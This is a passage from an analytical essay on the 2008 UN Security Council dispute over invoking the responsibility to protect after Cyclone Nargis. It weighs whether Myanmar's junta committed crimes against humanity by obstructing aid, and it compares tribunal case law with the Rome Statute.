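The simplest objection was that disasters are not among the four crimes. China and Britain both made it, although Britain had supported France's request for a briefing. John Sawers, the British ambassador, said on 8 May that the 2005 agreement did not concern "government responses to natural disasters", as quoted in the World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy's *The Responsibility to Protect and Its Application* (2008). Security Council Report found that many other UN members were seriously concerned that France was trying to widen the agreement.

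UN officials took the same position. When reporters asked whether Ban Ki-moon shared Kouchner's understanding of the doctrine, Ban's deputy spokesperson referred them to the 2005 definition, according to the UN transcript. Edward Luck, Ban's special adviser on the subject, told Lee, a journalist at the UN, in a written reply on 12 May that he thought it would be "a misapplication" to apply the doctrine to Myanmar "at this point". Governments had limited it to four crimes, he wrote, and had not agreed to apply it to anything else, however disturbing the circumstances.

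Luck was more careful than the officials who later cited him. He said he had limited knowledge of events on the ground. Asked whether failing to respond to a disaster could be a crime against humanity, he left the question to legal scholars and jurists. He thought older principles mattered more, since states had been responsible for the welfare of people on their territory long before 2005. That is true, but those older duties carry no promise of collective action if a government ignores them, and Kouchner wanted the doctrine to provide one.

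Lloyd Axworthy, who was Canada's foreign minister when it set up the 2001 Commission, gave the best-known reply. He backed Kouchner within days. In *Canada and the responsiblity to protect* (Axworthy 2008), he denied any moral distinction between an innocent person's death by "AK-47 or machete" and death from cholera or hunger after a government has refused aid. He argued that Canada had founded the Commission on a broad idea of human security that was not limited to one kind of danger. He held the same view four years later, when he told Global Brief (2012) that it made little difference whether a person was shot or starved.

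Axworthy is right that the Commission included natural catastrophes, but he misstates what world leaders endorsed in 2005. He wrote that the doctrine they endorsed covers a state that fails to protect its citizens from "mass atrocity or catastrophe". Paragraphs 138 and 139 of the World Summit Outcome do not mention catastrophe. His moral argument is a reason for states to adopt a wider rule, not evidence that they had already adopted one.

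Axworthy's moral argument also combines two claims. The first is that the cause of death makes no difference to the victim, which is hard to dispute and would cover any disaster that a government handled badly. The second is that blocking aid resembles killing. In *The Dilemma of Humanitarian Intervention* (Bajoria 2008), Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that people see it that way. He said that letting people die may be a crime of omission, which makes the government appear less culpable than one making war on its people. The second claim is narrower and would have helped France's case more, because it concerns something the junta did, and crimes against humanity were on the list of crimes covered by the responsibility to protect.

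Ramesh Thakur, unlike Axworthy, argued against bringing disasters under the responsibility to protect, though he accepted the moral premise. In his essay for E-International Relations, he saw no significant difference between soldiers who fire into crowds and a government that keeps help from disaster victims. But he concluded that the UN must act on the collective will of its members and not on the views of an independent commission, even one he had sat on. He wrote that bringing disasters in "by the back door" would strengthen suspicion of Western motives. Junk nevertheless places him among Kouchner's supporters, because he pointed out in May that the 2001 report had covered overwhelming natural catastrophes.

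The history of the 2005 text supports him, because governments could have restored the catastrophe clause and did not.

### How a complaint about the junta became an argument about storms

Kouchner complained that relief was waiting and the generals would not let it in. Junk concludes that Kouchner's reasoning was based mainly on the junta's behaviour rather than the storm itself. Liu answered that "the current issue of Myanmar is a natural disaster", and therefore not a matter for the Council. This was a fair description of the situation on the night of 2 May, but by the time Liu spoke on 8 May, aid workers were waiting for visas and the dispute was about why they were not getting them.

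Junk argues that shifting the debate from crimes against humanity to disaster response helped those who did not want to put pressure on the junta. Governments could find out whether storms were on the 2005 list by reading two paragraphs, but to judge whether the junta was committing a crime, they would have had to establish how much aid it was blocking, who was dying as a result and what the generals intended. They would have needed something like the briefing from John Holmes that the Council declined to hear. By answering the easier question, they could refuse France without defending the junta or giving any opinion on its conduct. The Council did not examine Gareth Evans's claim that the generals had a case to answer.

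According to Junk, China's representative likened the junta's handling of the cyclone to the French government's handling of the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people in France. The comparison implied that if a government's failure in a natural disaster could trigger the responsibility to protect, France should have been a candidate too. This is a fairly good answer to the broad version of the argument, in which a high death toll alone shows that a state is failing its people, since no one proposed forcing aid on France. But it doesn't answer the complaint that the junta turned help away, because France's failure was one of preparation and care.

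Junk's account needs some qualification, because Sawers did not overlook the junta's conduct. He explicitly excluded "government responses" from the responsibility to protect, but did not explain why a response could not itself be one of the crimes he had just listed. Luck saw the issue and set it aside.

France also made the shift easy. Kouchner named no crime in his statement of 7 May. Ten days later, Ripert warned about crimes against humanity, but in the words DW reported he spoke only of "a real risk". Two days after that, Kouchner dropped the legal argument. Supporters such as Axworthy credited him with making a clearer charge against the junta than he seems to have made in New York.

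A sharper accusation would probably not have produced a resolution either. In January 2007, before the cyclone, China and Russia had vetoed a resolution on the junta's repression in Myanmar. The change of question did let governments reject a rule about disasters, a position the 2005 text supported, without deciding whether a government that blocks aid after a disaster can commit one of the four crimes.

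### Whether the crisis threatened the peace

China, Russia and South Africa also argued that the crisis did not threaten international peace and security. This objection would have mattered even if France had never mentioned the responsibility to protect, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter requires such a threat.

The best reply is the Council's own record. In Resolution 794, of December 1992, it found that the human suffering in Somalia was a threat to international peace and security, and it authorised a military force to secure relief deliveries there. It reasoned similarly about Rwanda in Resolution 929, of June 1994. Junk adds Resolution 1296, of 2000, in which the Council treated obstructing aid workers' access to civilians in armed conflict as such a threat. He thinks most European governments were implicitly relying on precedents like these when they called for forceful action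 without naming the doctrine.

China had let the Somalia resolution pass. According to the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, China could distinguish that case because it had argued in 1992 that the Somali state had collapsed, so sovereignty did not apply. Myanmar, by contrast, had a government in control of its territory.

The distinction makes some practical sense, because a collapsed state has no authority to refuse aid and no national army to resist a relief force, and Myanmar had both. But whether a government is functioning only determines whose consent the Council lacks. It has little bearing on the legal question of whether mass suffering endangers other countries. The Charter's protection of domestic matters does not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII, whether or not a state has collapsed. Rwanda also still had a government of sorts in June 1994, and it was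 directing the genocide. A rule that shields functioning governments would give the most protection to those best able to obstruct relief.

China could have made a better argument by pointing out that none of the three resolutions concerned a natural disaster in peacetime. Somalia was in civil war in 1992, and Rwanda was in the middle of a war and a genocide, with refugees fleeing to neighbouring states. Nargis displaced hundreds of thousands of people, but mostly inside Myanmar, and no armed conflict was causing the hunger in the delta. France would therefore have been asking the Council to go further than it had before.

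The precedents therefore show that the Council could have found a threat to the peace, but not that it had to. The Charter leaves that judgement to the Council's members. Liu was wrong if he meant that the Council had no power to consider the matter, but his position was more defensible if he meant that it had never treated a storm as a threat to the peace and that China would not agree to do so now.

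### Other forums

Indonesia's ambassador, Marty Natalegawa, said there were better forums than the Council for the humanitarian side of the crisis, and he did not want to give it "a political spin". Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore also preferred a regional response, by Junk's account, and India sent help early but kept a low profile. South Africa told other members that a strongly worded resolution was not an appropriate way to deal with Myanmar.

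ASEAN's members also preferred their own organisation because it operates on a principle of non-intervention in one another's affairs. *Crisis in Myanmar and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, explained that ASEAN would not want to set a dangerous precedent by endorsing forced aid. The commentary also criticised ASEAN for staying largely silent about the junta's refusal of help, and warned that it risked looking ineffective.

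This objection is weak because every alternative forum depended on the junta's consent. The UN's relief system works under General Assembly Resolution 46/182 of 1991, which requires full respect for a state's sovereignty. UN officials could coordinate aid and plead for access, but they could not order the generals to open the delta. Natalegawa denied that this was a difficulty, saying on 8 May that Myanmar already showed "a readiness" to open itself to assistance. The next day, the junta announced that it would take no foreign relief workers.

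Jan Egeland, Holmes's predecessor as the UN's humanitarian chief, took the regional argument to mean that if the junta would listen to its neighbours and trading partners, then China, India and ASEAN had to use their influence on it. "The ball is in their court," he told AFP. The states that objected to the forum had a good case only if they then made an effort in the one they preferred. They did, and ASEAN helped to open access later in May. This supports Indonesia's position better than anything Natalegawa said at the time, although it cannot show that the same route would work with a government that trusted none of its neighbours.

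### The fear of a pretext

The fear of abuse that had already shaped the 2005 negotiations also lay behind the procedural arguments. Bajoria notes that former colonies have long seen any kind of intervention as a threat to their sovereignty. The World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy, which campaigned for the doctrine, opposed Kouchner partly for this reason. It thought many governments already misread the doctrine as a charter for colonialist intervention and would see its use in Myanmar as a ploy to change the regime. At a panel discussion in New York on 12 June, one participant called the debate politically naïve and said it showed why developing countries saw the doctrine as a licence for Western intervention, according to a summary by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect.

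Supporters of France could answer that the Security Council veto was a safeguard, since no Western state could lawfully have used the doctrine to invade Myanmar against the wishes of China and Russia. Kouchner had taken the matter to the Council. The risk of abuse is just as real with genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and states had accepted the doctrine for those four crimes.

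This is a good answer about the law, but some people were already looking for a way around the Council. Burma Campaign UK's *China Blocking UN Responsibility To Protect Action For Burma* (2008) said on 15 May that there was no hope left of Council action and that governments with ships off the coast "must act unilaterally". Commentators cited Kosovo, or the havens that Western forces set up for Iraqi Kurds in 1991, as models for acting without authorisation. One Australian academic wanted the West to be ready to fight its way in. No government proposed this, and the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect points out that such ideas went well beyond what France was asking for. Even so, a government that feared a pretext for intervention could have seen them as confirmation.

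A disaster trigger could also have exposed large states to outside judgement. India refused international aid after the 2004 tsunami and the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, and one Indian analyst attributed this to its wish to look like an emerging power. The Sichuan earthquake struck China on 12 May 2008, while the French proposal was still under discussion. China accepted foreign aid, but Cohen (2008), in *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect*, criticised both China and Myanmar for turning away aid workers from outside Asia. The Commission's clause probably wouldn't have applied to India or China, but someone would have had to judge whether they were coping, and neither country would have wanted the Security Council to do it.

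### Whether invoking the doctrine would do harm

Holmes raised a more practical objection on 7 May, saying "I'm not sure that invading them would be a very sensible option" and doubting that it would help the people the UN was trying to reach. Luck gave Lee five objections to dropping food from the air: people might fight over it, much of the area was under water, aircraft could not supply the missing medical staff, the drops would be hard to aim, and violating Myanmar's airspace would make the junta more suspicious.

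British ministers argued along similar lines. Junk writes that Douglas Alexander, the international development secretary, rejected public debate about the doctrine as incendiary. The BBC's *Forcing aid to Burma 'incendiary'* reports that he was describing something narrower, the threat to drop aid without permission. James Purnell, another minister, worried that military action might stop help from getting through, and that survivors would be in a difficult position if they accepted food their own government had forbidden. Menzies Campbell, a former leader of the opposition Liberal Democrats, thought Britain might have a moral obligation but no legal right to impose aid, and expected Myanmar's army to resist.

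The British position then loosened. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, said that "all instruments of the UN should be available", which Junk takes to include military force, though diplomacy remained the preferred course. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reports that Britain "backtracked somewhat" and would welcome a discussion of the doctrine. By 15 May RSIS thought Britain had changed its stance on forced delivery, but that probably overstates the change. Security Council Report noted a day earlier that Gordon Brown, the prime minister, was still sensitive to the need for the junta's consent and seemed to favour a high-level UN meeting outside the Council. Britain was keeping more options open, but in these statements it neither withdrew Sawers's reading of the 2005 text nor adopted France's legal argument.

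The United States wanted much of what France wanted but avoided appealing to the responsibility to protect. Its ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, came close when he said that a government "has responsibility to protect its own people", but he did not invoke the doctrine and went on to urge the junta to accept help. On 8 May Washington had not ruled out air drops without permission, AFP reported, but the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the same day that he could not imagine them, according to a press report reposted by Please Help Burma (2008). He later accused the junta of "criminal neglect" but did not name a specific crime.

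Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned China's foreign minister and asked him to use Beijing's influence with the junta. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect credits this approach with persuading the junta to accept American military relief flights. Junk writes that the United States showed restraint because its military was overstretched in Iraq and Afghanistan and because officials did not want to appear to be exploiting the storm to change the regime. Remarks by Laura Bush, the president's wife, had at first created that impression. Germany's leaders likewise called for decisive UN action without mentioning the doctrine, although their development minister had invoked it.

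Much of this practical case was against air drops and invasion, but invoking the doctrine required neither. Axworthy described it as a toolbox of political, economic and diplomatic measures, with force as a last resort. Cohen, a human rights specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thought the Council should have met under the doctrine to consider what steps to take, with the threat of stronger action as leverage. In her view, the natural disaster had quickly become a man-made one. But a frightened government may see even the milder measures as a threat, particularly when Kouchner had spoken of imposing aid and a French ship was on its way. Participants in the June panel disagreed about whether the calls for outside action had frightened the junta or pushed it to cooperate.

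Thakur was more concerned about the future of the responsibility to protect (R2P). He could "think of no better way to damage R2P beyond repair" in Asia than to have Western soldiers deliver aid into Myanmar. He expected that trying to invoke the doctrine would save nobody in the delta and would feed a backlash that would fracture the 2005 agreement, leaving the next victims of mass killing with less help. If he was right, a person who cared only about saving lives should not have raised the doctrine in May 2008.

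Someone on the June panel replied that the doctrine was a "sturdy pot", not a "delicate vase", and that states must sometimes take it down from the shelf and use it. This argument has some merit, because the doctrine can't protect people if nobody is willing to invoke it. The harm is also hard to measure. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect blamed Kouchner for hardening opinion in the Council, but thought that China, Indonesia and Vietnam would probably have been sceptical about involving the Council whatever he had proposed. Despite his own objection, Thakur thought it would be short-sighted to rule the doctrine out if large numbers of people began dying from the cyclone's after-effects.

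### Law, prudence and interest

Junk attributes the refusals to a different legal reading of the doctrine and a preference for staying out or leaving the matter to the region. He finds that China's statements mix the two. A rough way to separate them is to ask what each government would have done if its stated objection had disappeared.

Britain objected on legal grounds to France's use of the responsibility to protect, but most of its position did not depend on that objection. John Sawers, its UN ambassador, rejected Kouchner's reading of the 2005 World Summit agreement, while his government supported a Security Council briefing and pressed the junta for access. British ministers also worried that forced aid would backfire, and they would have worried about this even if the doctrine had covered disasters.

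By contrast, China's 2007 veto suggests that a better legal argument would not have won its vote, although its legal point about the list was correct. Inter Press Service (2008) listed China's interests in Myanmar, including heavy investment in natural resources and the loans, weapons and political backing it gave the junta. But Junk writes that China also publicly criticised Myanmar for the first time over Nargis and helped diplomats gain access. It seems to have wanted aid to arrive without the Council getting involved.

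South Africa and Indonesia are less likely than China to have refused out of hostility to the doctrine. South Africa had led African support for it in 2005, and Junk describes Indonesia as generally supportive. Their refusal is therefore better evidence than China's that governments sincerely understood the agreement to exclude disasters, although Indonesia also had an interest in keeping its region united.

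The legal objection, that natural disasters were not on the list of crimes covered by the responsibility to protect, would have been equally strong if the death toll had doubled. A higher toll would have weakened the practical objections of Holmes, Alexander and Thakur, because they depended on what the junta was likely to do and how many people could be saved by working with it.

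## Whether blocking the aid was a crime against humanity

The refusals in May 2008 to extend the responsibility to protect to disasters left one argument for applying it to Myanmar. If the junta was committing a crime against humanity by blocking aid, the doctrine already applied, without adding disasters to the list of crimes agreed in 2005. Most ambassadors avoided the question of whether it was such a crime. Outside the Security Council, two committed supporters of the doctrine gave opposite answers within four days.

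### Evans's claim and the reply to it

Evans (2008), in *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities* (Guardian, 12 May), agreed with Kouchner's critics that the doctrine was not about natural disasters. But he thought it did apply if the generals' denial of relief to hundreds of thousands of people at immediate risk of death was itself a crime against humanity.

Evans relied on the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 7 lists the acts that can be crimes against humanity, ending with "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to health. Evans claimed only that the generals had a prima facie case to answer. He expected lawyers to argue about the rest, "not least on the question of intent".

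The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect called this "a tenuous line of argument" on 16 May. Its analysts said the junta was not attacking civilians in the delta, refusing all aid, or stopping agencies already deployed there, and they saw no evidence that it intended to cause great suffering. Their point about the agencies was too generous to the junta, which was then keeping foreign aid workers out of the delta even if they had visas. The World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy had been more cautious a week earlier. It said there could be a case if the refusal caused massive loss of life, but thought intent would be hard to show now that the junta was accepting limited help.

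Others sided with Evans. In PBS's *Blocking the Good Samaritan in Burma*, a commentator accepted Edward Luck's narrow reading of the doctrine but still called the deliberate blocking of aid a crime against humanity. Cohen attributes the same argument to Kouchner, though Kouchner had not named any crime on 7 May.

These arguments were short and made in haste. In 2010, Ford examined each element of the crime, using mainly the judgments of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. With one exception, he considered only what foreign governments could have known within a month of the storm. He did not claim that the generals were guilty, which only a trial could establish.

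### Why the other three crimes do not fit

Ford dismisses the other three crimes in a footnote. There was no armed conflict in the delta, and he found no evidence that the junta was trying to destroy an ethnic or religious group or drive one out. From late May, soldiers evicted survivors from camps, but apparently without regard to their ethnicity or religion.

A crime against humanity requires a listed act, such as murder, committed as part of an attack on civilians. The attack requirement separates the crime from ordinary murder, and it was the harder of the two to apply to the junta.

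### Killing by omission

Ramesh Thakur made the moral point in E-International Relations that blocking help can be as bad as shooting people. Under the case law that Ford used, an omission can likewise be murder if the accused intends it to cause death and the victim dies as a result.

Ford does not address a condition that the judges attached to this rule. An omission is criminal only if the accused had a legal duty to act, which is why a passer-by who ignores a drowning stranger is usually not a murderer. A state clearly has duties towards people on its territory, but it is less clear that each general personally had a duty to provide the survivors with food and medicine. A prosecutor would have had to show that each accused general had such a duty.

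However, much of what the junta did was active obstruction rather than omission. It turned back an aircraft and seized the World Food Programme's supplies, and its police stopped aid workers on the roads. Soldiers also confiscated supplies from residents who tried to hand them out, according to press reports that Ford cites. These acts would have been the prosecution's best evidence, because prosecutors would not have had to argue that the junta had a duty to act.

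### Murder and the cause of death

Under the case law Ford used, murder requires a death, an act or omission by the accused that caused it, and an intent to kill or seriously injure in the reasonable knowledge that death was likely. He had no estimate of how many people died for lack of aid. But most survivors had received none after three weeks, and a survey found that more than 60 per cent of people in the affected areas lacked adequate clean water. He thought it reasonable to infer in May that people were dying who would have lived with prompt help.

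In law, a death can have more than one cause, so blaming the cyclone for these deaths would not have been a defence for the generals if their own conduct contributed substantially. Ford argues that it did, because food, boats and experts were waiting nearby and the junta would not let enough of them in.

His inference is good enough for a decision in May 2008 but rather weak for a trial. Prosecutors would have had to prove that particular people died, and that aid would have reached them in time and saved them. Even open borders might not have been enough for villages that only helicopters could reach. The second wave of deaths was probably much smaller than relief workers had forecast. That would not defeat a murder charge, which requires only one death, but it would leave fewer cases to prove.

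### Intent and motive

Commentators attributed the junta's conduct to motives such as paranoia about foreigners, a wish to hide the scale of the disaster and a determination to stay in power. None of these amounts to wanting farmers in the delta to die, which may be why intent seemed so hard to prove.

Ford answers that these are motives, or reasons for acting, and that the legal test is intent. Intent covers what a person means to do or knows will follow. A man who burns down his house for the insurance money, knowing that his lodger is asleep upstairs, may be guilty of murder even though he does not want to kill the lodger.

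The tribunals also accepted indirect intent, under which accused people intended a death if they knew it was a probable consequence of their conduct, went ahead anyway, and the death occurred. Knowing that death was possible was not enough, and neither was gross negligence. Ford thinks the generals met this test because they kept refusing or limiting available aid while the world's press reported that survivors had no food or clean water.

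This also weakens the argument that some aid was getting through, since other survivors were still being denied it. Partial access is evidence that the generals did not want everyone to die, but indirect intent does not require a wish to kill.

A better defence for the junta's leaders would have been that they did not know their restrictions would kill people. This would be true if they believed their own claim that all the victims had received relief. Ford considers ignorance implausible given the news coverage, and Ban Ki-moon's letter to Than Shwe supports Ford's view. But officers in a military dictatorship have good reason to send their superiors favourable reports, so a court would have wanted to see what Than Shwe's own officials told him.

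### Extermination

Extermination is killing on a massive scale. Under Article 7(2)(b) of the Rome Statute, it includes inflicting conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", such as depriving people of access to food and medicine. This is the closest the Statute comes to describing the events in the delta. The victims can be any part of a population, whereas the similar wording in the definition of genocide applies only to protected groups.

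The judges set no minimum number of deaths for extermination. Ford cites a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment in which at least 1,669 deaths were enough, and notes that other judges had convicted with as few as 733. Because so many survivors had received no aid, he thought there was reason in May to believe that deaths had reached a comparable scale. He also cites a late June report suggesting that fewer people had died than expected, and accepts that this would make extermination harder to prove at trial.

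The word "calculated" is a further obstacle, because it suggests that the perpetrator designed the conditions to destroy people, or at least adopted them for that purpose. The junta's restrictions look more like an attempt to control foreigners and relief supplies by men who cared little about the harm to survivors. Ford avoids the difficulty by applying the tribunals' test of indirect intent, but a judge who started from the Statute's wording might not apply that test.

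### Other inhumane acts

Evans had chosen a charge that does not require proof of any deaths. The evidence of suffering was much stronger than the evidence of killing, though some of it came from later surveys. Ford cites the joint damage assessment, which found that the cyclone had damaged almost three-quarters of the delta's health facilities. More than 65 per cent of households reported illness in the following weeks, including fevers and diarrhoea.

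The junta did not cause all of this suffering, and Ford would hold it responsible only for what the lack of aid added. He estimated from press reports about the supplies on waiting ships that hundreds of thousands of people would otherwise have received help.

It is unsettled whether withholding food, water, shelter and medical care is grave enough on its own to count as an inhumane act. The tribunals had usually counted it as one when guards did it to people they were also imprisoning or beating. Ford found one appeal judgment that seemed to treat the deprivation of food and water as sufficient by itself, in a single paragraph about detained Bosnian Muslims. Detainees depend on their captors for food. The delta's survivors were not prisoners, but the flooding and roadblocks left many of them nearly as dependent. Applying the judgment to them would be a modest and defensible extension.

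### Evictions, stolen aid and missing warnings

The evictions from relief camps may be the clearest example of a listed act, forcible transfer. This means moving people by coercion, without legal justification, from a place where they are lawfully present, and it does not require any deaths. Ford thought all the elements appeared to be present and that the junta's talk of moving on to reconstruction was a sham. But the evictions began only in late May, when aid was increasing and the worst harm had probably already happened, so they could not support the case for acting earlier in the month.

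Ford was more doubtful that the theft of aid was a crime against humanity. An official who sold rice meant for starving people might be guilty of murder, but Ford did not find enough consistent evidence that the thefts were government policy. He also rejected persecution, which requires discrimination against a group, because the junta seemed to treat all the survivors alike.

In *Seeking Justice for Burma*, the American law professor Newton goes further, alleging that officials made aid conditional on votes, military service and forced labour. His report is a work of advocacy, written for Burmese opposition bodies that wanted the UN to reject the junta's credentials. He counts imposing these conditions as an inhumane act, but if officials did withhold food from people over their votes, that would also support a charge of persecution.

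Newton and Ford also disagree about the failure to warn people before the storm. Newton calls it murder. He notes that India's meteorological department sent its first advisory on 26 April and on 30 April gave Myanmar the storm's likely route and points of landfall. According to a report he cites, state media issued no alert until the afternoon of 2 May. Ford found no prediction of a humanitarian disaster in 33 news reports from before the landfall, and he cites a report that state newspapers had carried warnings. Newton makes a good case that the junta knew where the storm was heading. For the failure to be murder, the junta would also have had to know that its silence would probably kill people, and Ford is right that the evidence for this is weak.

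### Whether there was an attack

The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect simply stated that there was no attack. That seems right in the ordinary sense of the word, since no soldiers were firing on villages in the delta, but the legal meaning is wider. The Rwanda tribunal treated apartheid as an example of an attack without violence, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attack could include any mistreatment of the civilian population.

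Ford first planned to argue that the cyclone itself was an attack, and that any disaster with mass casualties should count as one. He abandoned the idea because it would have turned unrelated crimes committed after a storm into crimes against humanity. He also thought it was unnecessary, because he considered the junta's policy of refusing aid to be an attack itself.

He argues that an attack is a course of conduct made up of acts such as murder and inhumane treatment, and that the junta committed such acts each time it kept aid from people who needed it, which it did across the whole delta. In his view, the attack was widespread because about 1.8 million people had received no aid after three weeks, and systematic because the junta's leaders gave the orders. The leaders knew about the attack, he says, because it consisted of their own decisions.

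Ford denies that this is circular, arguing that the requirement of an attack exists to exclude isolated crimes and that these were not isolated. That is fair, but the same facts must then prove both the crime and the attack. If the refusal of aid was not murder or an inhumane act, little else could count as an attack.

The harder requirement is that the attack be "directed against" civilians, which judges have taken to mean that civilians must be its primary object. Ford reasons that the junta knew its policy would cause crimes and that the victims would be civilians. But a government can know that a policy will hurt people without directing it at them. The generals could say that they were aiming at foreign soldiers and aid workers, and that the survivors suffered as a consequence. This explains the refusal of American helicopters quite well, but not why soldiers took food from Burmese residents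 who were trying to give it away.

### Where the International Criminal Court is stricter

Ford says he is not asking to expand the law, and this is largely true of the tribunals' case law. The Rome Statute is narrower in several respects. It never bound Myanmar, which was not a party, and governments did not say in 2005 which definition of the crimes they meant. But 108 states had joined the statute by the time Ford wrote, and he treats its definition of an attack as generally accepted.

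Under Article 7(2)(a), an attack must involve the repeated commission of listed acts, so other mistreatment is not enough. The conduct must also be "pursuant to or in furtherance of a State or organizational policy" to commit the attack. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2002 that customary law did not require a policy. Ford does not treat policy as a separate element, but he concludes that the junta deliberately chose to deny aid and enforced that choice through officials at every level.

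Under the Elements of Crimes, a companion text that the ICC's member states adopted in 2002, the acts need not be a military attack, but such a policy requires the state to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. In exceptional circumstances, a state can do this by deliberately failing to act, if it consciously aims to encourage the attack. But a policy "cannot be inferred solely from the absence of governmental or organizational action".

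This rule protects governments that are merely poor or incompetent. If all the junta had done was send too few helicopters, nobody could have inferred a policy of attack from that. But the rule does not cover the seizures and roadblocks, because they were actions.

It is easy to show that the junta had a policy of keeping foreigners out of the delta, but much harder to show that it had a policy of attacking the people who lived there. Prosecutors could argue that the two became the same once the generals knew that keeping foreigners out meant mass suffering and continued anyway. I think this is the best argument available, but it would also apply to many other policies. Governments quite often keep policies that they know will lead to deaths, such as refusing food imports during a shortage, and few lawyers would call all of these attacks on civilians. Article 22 of the Rome Statute tells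 judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

The mental element is also stricter. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the ICC's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, pre-trial judges accepted in January 2007 that knowingly running a risk could be enough, and this was still the position when Nargis struck. Other pre-trial judges rejected that view in June 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. In 2014 the Appeals Chamber required virtual certainty, so Ford's test of probable death would no longer be enough at the ICC.

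The junta's conduct might meet the stricter test too. If well over a million people go without aid for weeks, and many of them lack clean water, it is close to certain that some people who could have lived will die, even though no general could have been virtually certain that a particular child would. It is unclear whether judges would accept this statistical certainty for murder. The argument is stronger for inhumane acts, because great suffering was already visible.

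The ICC also defines inhumane acts slightly more narrowly. Its Statute requires great suffering or serious injury to health, whereas the tribunals accepted a serious attack on human dignity. This would make little difference for hungry and sick survivors.

### How much proof the Security Council would have needed

The Council had to decide within days, so its decision should not be compared to a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Ford points out that if the Council had to wait for such proof, the doctrine could never save anyone. Governments had promised "timely and decisive" action, but investigators usually need a year or more. They also need witnesses and documents, which a government that won't admit doctors is unlikely to provide.

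He looked for a standard in the earlier stages of international criminal procedure. Prosecutors at some courts can open an investigation at their own discretion, which he thought too subjective. Judges confirm charges only if the prosecution presents a prima facie case or something similar, which he thought too demanding in an emergency. He settled on the standards for arresting a suspect, which differ in wording between courts but in his view hardly differ in practice. By this standard, the Council should have an objectively reasonable basis, usually a reliable and consistent body of evidence, to believe that a crime against humanity has occurred.

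By this standard, the dispute of May 2008 was about the wrong question. Evans said there was a prima facie case and the Asia Pacific Centre said there was not, though probably neither was using the phrase in its technical sense. Ford's question was easier to answer. He thought that reports from newspapers, the UN and aid agencies agreed well enough to give a reasonable basis to believe that there had been an attack and that murder, extermination and other inhumane acts had been committed. Later news that fewer people had died might help a defendant, but it could not change what the Council had reason to believe in May.

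I find his standard sensible, but the 2005 text requires manifest failure, which seems to mean more than a reasonable suspicion. The two are compatible if the failure must be obvious but its legal classification need only be reasonable. It was obvious in mid-May that most survivors were getting no aid. A government that feared pretexts for intervention could still object that this standard is too low to justify coercive action against a state.

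Ford also sees an advantage in the 2005 decision to limit the doctrine to specific crimes. The earlier threshold, "large-scale loss of life", was vague and political, whereas crimes have definitions that lawyers can apply. Governments that wanted to restrict the doctrine may therefore have made it harder to dismiss a case without giving legal reasons. In 2008 they still did so over Nargis, by treating it as a natural disaster.

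If the Council acted because it believed a crime was under way, Ford thinks it would have at least a moral obligation to refer the matter to the ICC. Without a referral, the court could have acted only if Myanmar accepted its jurisdiction. Ford thought a mixed national and international tribunal, set up after a change of government, was more likely. But the prospect of a trial would have given the generals another reason to keep witnesses out, when in May 2008 Ban needed them to approve visas.

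### A crime does not settle the remedy

Barber (2009), in *The responsibility to protect the survivors of natural disaster*, concluded that the junta's restrictions fell short of what would justify military intervention. She thought force might be warranted in another case, if a government refused access completely enough and the needs were immense enough. Her conclusion doesn't contradict Ford's, because he asked whether there was enough evidence of a crime to invoke the doctrine, which also covers diplomacy and sanctions. He too doubted the case for force, because the junta would probably have responded by shutting down the UN's relief operation, and hundreds of thousands of people were depending on it.

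Other scholars go further than Barber and hold that the refusal of aid was a crime against humanity, and that it clearly met the threshold for considering the responsibility to protect. But they also think the advocates of military action badly underestimated the damage it does.

Barber emphasizes how completely a government refuses aid. This matters in deciding whether to invade, because the more aid is already arriving, the more an invasion puts at risk. It is a weaker test of whether there was a crime. Ford pointed out that a cynical government could admit just enough aid to make intervention too dangerous. He found no sign that the junta had planned this, but its partial concessions had that effect.

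I think Ford is right that the Council had a reasonable basis in May 2008 to suspect murder and other inhumane acts. His case for an attack directed against civilians is arguable but not strong, and at the ICC it would probably have failed on the policy requirement. So the legal argument Kouchner gave up on 19 May was serious, though far from certain to succeed. No court has tried the case, so the right-hand column is a judgement of how each element would probably fare.

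| Element | Ford's view of the evidence in May 2008 | Under the Rome Statute, at a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Met | Doubtful: hard to tie particular deaths to the refusal of aid |
| Extermination | Met, but weaker once the feared deaths did not appear | Probably missing: little sign of conditions "calculated" to destroy people |
| Other inhumane acts | Met | Probably met, if withholding aid is grave enough on its own |
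| Forcible transfer | Met, but only from late May | Doubtful: few details of how soldiers forced people out |
| Persecution | Missing | Missing, unless officials withheld aid on political grounds |
| Causation | Met: the refusal contributed substantially | Met for suffering, doubtful for individual deaths |
| Intent | Met: the generals knew that deaths were probable | Doubtful for murder, stronger for great suffering |
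| Widespread or systematic | Met on both counts | Met in scale, if the conduct was an attack |
| Directed against civilians | Met | Doubtful: the generals may have been aiming at foreigners |
| State policy to commit the attack | Not treated separately, though he found a deliberate policy of denying aid | Doubtful, and probably the weakest point |
| Knowledge of the attack | Met for the leaders | Met, if there was an attack |

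## How later practice kept disasters out, 2009 to 2026

The Security Council never decided whether the junta had committed a crime against humanity. UN officials and governments instead took up the simpler question of whether disasters as such fall under the responsibility to protect. By 2010 they had largely agreed that they do not, as China and Britain had said in May 2008.

### The 2009 report and debate

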